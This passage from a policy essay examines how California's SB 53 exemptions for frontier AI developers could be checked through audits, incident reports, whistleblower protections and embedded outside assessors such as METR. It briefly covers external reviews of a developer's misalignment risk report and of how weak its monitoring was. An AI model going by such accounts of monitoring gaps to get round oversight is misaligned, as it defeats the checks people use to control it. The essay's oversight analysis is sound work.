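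Even so, random audits suit an exemption with many small claimants, such as the EU's exemption for hiring tools that their makers judge harmless. Auditing every claimant would cost too much, and an undetected wrongful claim usually does limited damage.

They don't suit frontier developers. If there are only five and one claims an exemption wrongly, an agency that audits one of them will probably clear an honest company and learn nothing about the others. Each of the five may also be running models that could do enormous harm, and examining them all takes only five audits. **An agency should sample small claimants and examine the few large ones directly.**

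### Incident reports

An incident can expose a wrongful claim to an exemption even when nobody was looking for one. If a model supposedly limited to a staff trial damages a customer's data, investigators will ask why it was handling that data. SB 53 lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the company to report one.

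Misuse that hasn't yet hurt anyone produces no incident to report. *The Next Web* describes a similar safety gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, those filters didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. This wasn't misuse of a legal exemption, and the public learned of it because Anthropic described it in a risk report. None of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident covers a missing filter that has led to no harm.

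The same risk report mentioned an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have had little chance of knowing the model existed.

Incident reports are also a poor measure of how common misuse is. A company that watches its models closely will find more incidents than a careless one, so a rise in reports could mean that monitoring has improved.

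### Employees who report misuse

Employees can notice things an auditor would struggle to find, such as a test that has become the company's normal way of working. SB 53 protects certain employees who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. When someone reports through a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the developer must also send them monthly updates on its response.

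The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of the 300 engineers in the running example would fall outside it, though they know best how the company uses the model. An older California law protects any employee who tells a public body about a suspected violation of the law. That would help an engineer who knew that the company had filed a false notice, but not one who was worried about a dangerous use that the exemption allowed.

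Contractors lost their protection late in the bill's passage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Companies may reasonably worry that a contractor who also works for a rival could leak secrets, but a confidential report to the Attorney General carries little of that risk. Excluding contractors leaves out people well placed to notice a problem. The 50,000 people who used Anthropic's models without the bioweapon filters got their access through contractors' platforms, and some of them might have noticed a model answering questions it should have refused.

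A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky it can be for an employee to talk to outsiders, even ones the company has invited in. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside AI-safety organisation (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

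ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also includes the researchers' very different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate July's breach at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

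OpenAI hasn't published the details that would show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. But colleagues can become more cautious without knowing who is right. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

METR is a private organisation, so it also isn't among the recipients SB 53 lists. An employee who tells an evaluator about misuse can't rely on the law's protection for that conversation, even if the employer invited the evaluator. Legislators could add evaluators to the list, and companies could put in writing, before an evaluation starts, what staff may tell the evaluator.

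### Outside assessors

An assessor with access to a company's staff and records can do the close examination of a single developer that the audit arithmetic shows is needed. METR did this kind of work at Anthropic several times in 2026. None of its reviews tested a claim to a legal exemption, but they show what a close examination involves and what problems can arise.

The first row of the table below covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) assessed before its release. The second covers a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The third covers METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

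| Published | METR's main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview from Anthropic, plus ten working days of access to the model | It could review and edit the summary |
| 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | It could redact the review or veto publication, but made no redactions |
| 5 November | Eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews, and internal data | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

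*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because its safeguards were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. So even a short review of one confidential document changed what an expert reader would conclude.

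By November, METR had much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used about two and a half full-time staff to review data on Anthropic's training compute, headcount and use of AI. Internal records like these could confirm or contradict a notice about an exemption.

The same access let METR question Anthropic's judgement about itself. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI would automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A developer that decides for itself whether it qualifies for an exemption makes a similar judgement, usually with no outsider checking it.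 METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Directly examining a small number of developers would be feasible. METR's study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it once a year at five developers would take around 140 person-weeks, or three people working full-time. But METR was studying one broad question, and checking every exemption a company claims could take longer.

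### From voluntary access to legal access

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

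Putting the arrangement into law would answer part of a strong objection. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that the company can revoke any authority METR has there. Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can remove them for asking awkward questions, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. That is a good reason for legislators to write the terms themselves, though it doesn't make embedded evaluators a bad idea.

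California's 2026 laws on independent verifiers (Senate Bill 813) and AI auditors (Assembly Bill 1405) begin to set up a system that doesn't depend on one company's invitation. The auditor law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws. But approved verifiers and registered auditors won't find misuse at a frontier developer unless a law or contract gives them access. Newsom has recommended making independent testing compulsory, which would give them that access.

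### Secrets, payment and false accusations

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said its November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. These are fair reasons to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from an official who has to judge whether a claim is valid.

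SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An exemption notice could follow the same rule, except that the regulator would be entitled to read the full version. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, so the regulator might have to read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

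Payment is a separate problem, because an assessor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to lose the client. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though the company gave METR free use of its models for the work. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

An unpaid assessor can still have reasons to be lenient. METR needs companies' permission to study them. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people too. SE Gyges thinks METR would often have to recuse itself if it had to meet accountants' standards of independence. Such ties are hard to avoid because the pool of experts is small. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues,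 one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53.

California could reduce the financial pressure on assessors by choosing them itself and paying them from a levy on developers. Assessors would then not lose next year's work over a harsh finding. They could still have friends at a developer or hope for a job there, so the state could also require them to disclose friendships and wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined.

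Wrongful accusations may be the most underrated problem. Suppose an agency screens claims, perhaps by comparing notices with cloud bills, and flags 90 percent of wrongful claims and only 10 percent of honest ones. If 20 of 200 claims are wrongful, it will flag 18 of those and 18 honest ones, so half of the flagged companies will have done nothing wrong. If only four claims are wrongful, that share rises to about five in six.

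When a company is flagged, the agency should therefore ask it for an explanation before imposing a penalty or issuing a press release. This matters even more with frontier developers, because when there are only five, journalists can easily work out which one the agency means. A company might have rented extra chips to serve a sudden rush of customers, which it could prove in an afternoon. The agency could give it two weeks to explain in private and order it to preserve its records in the meantime.
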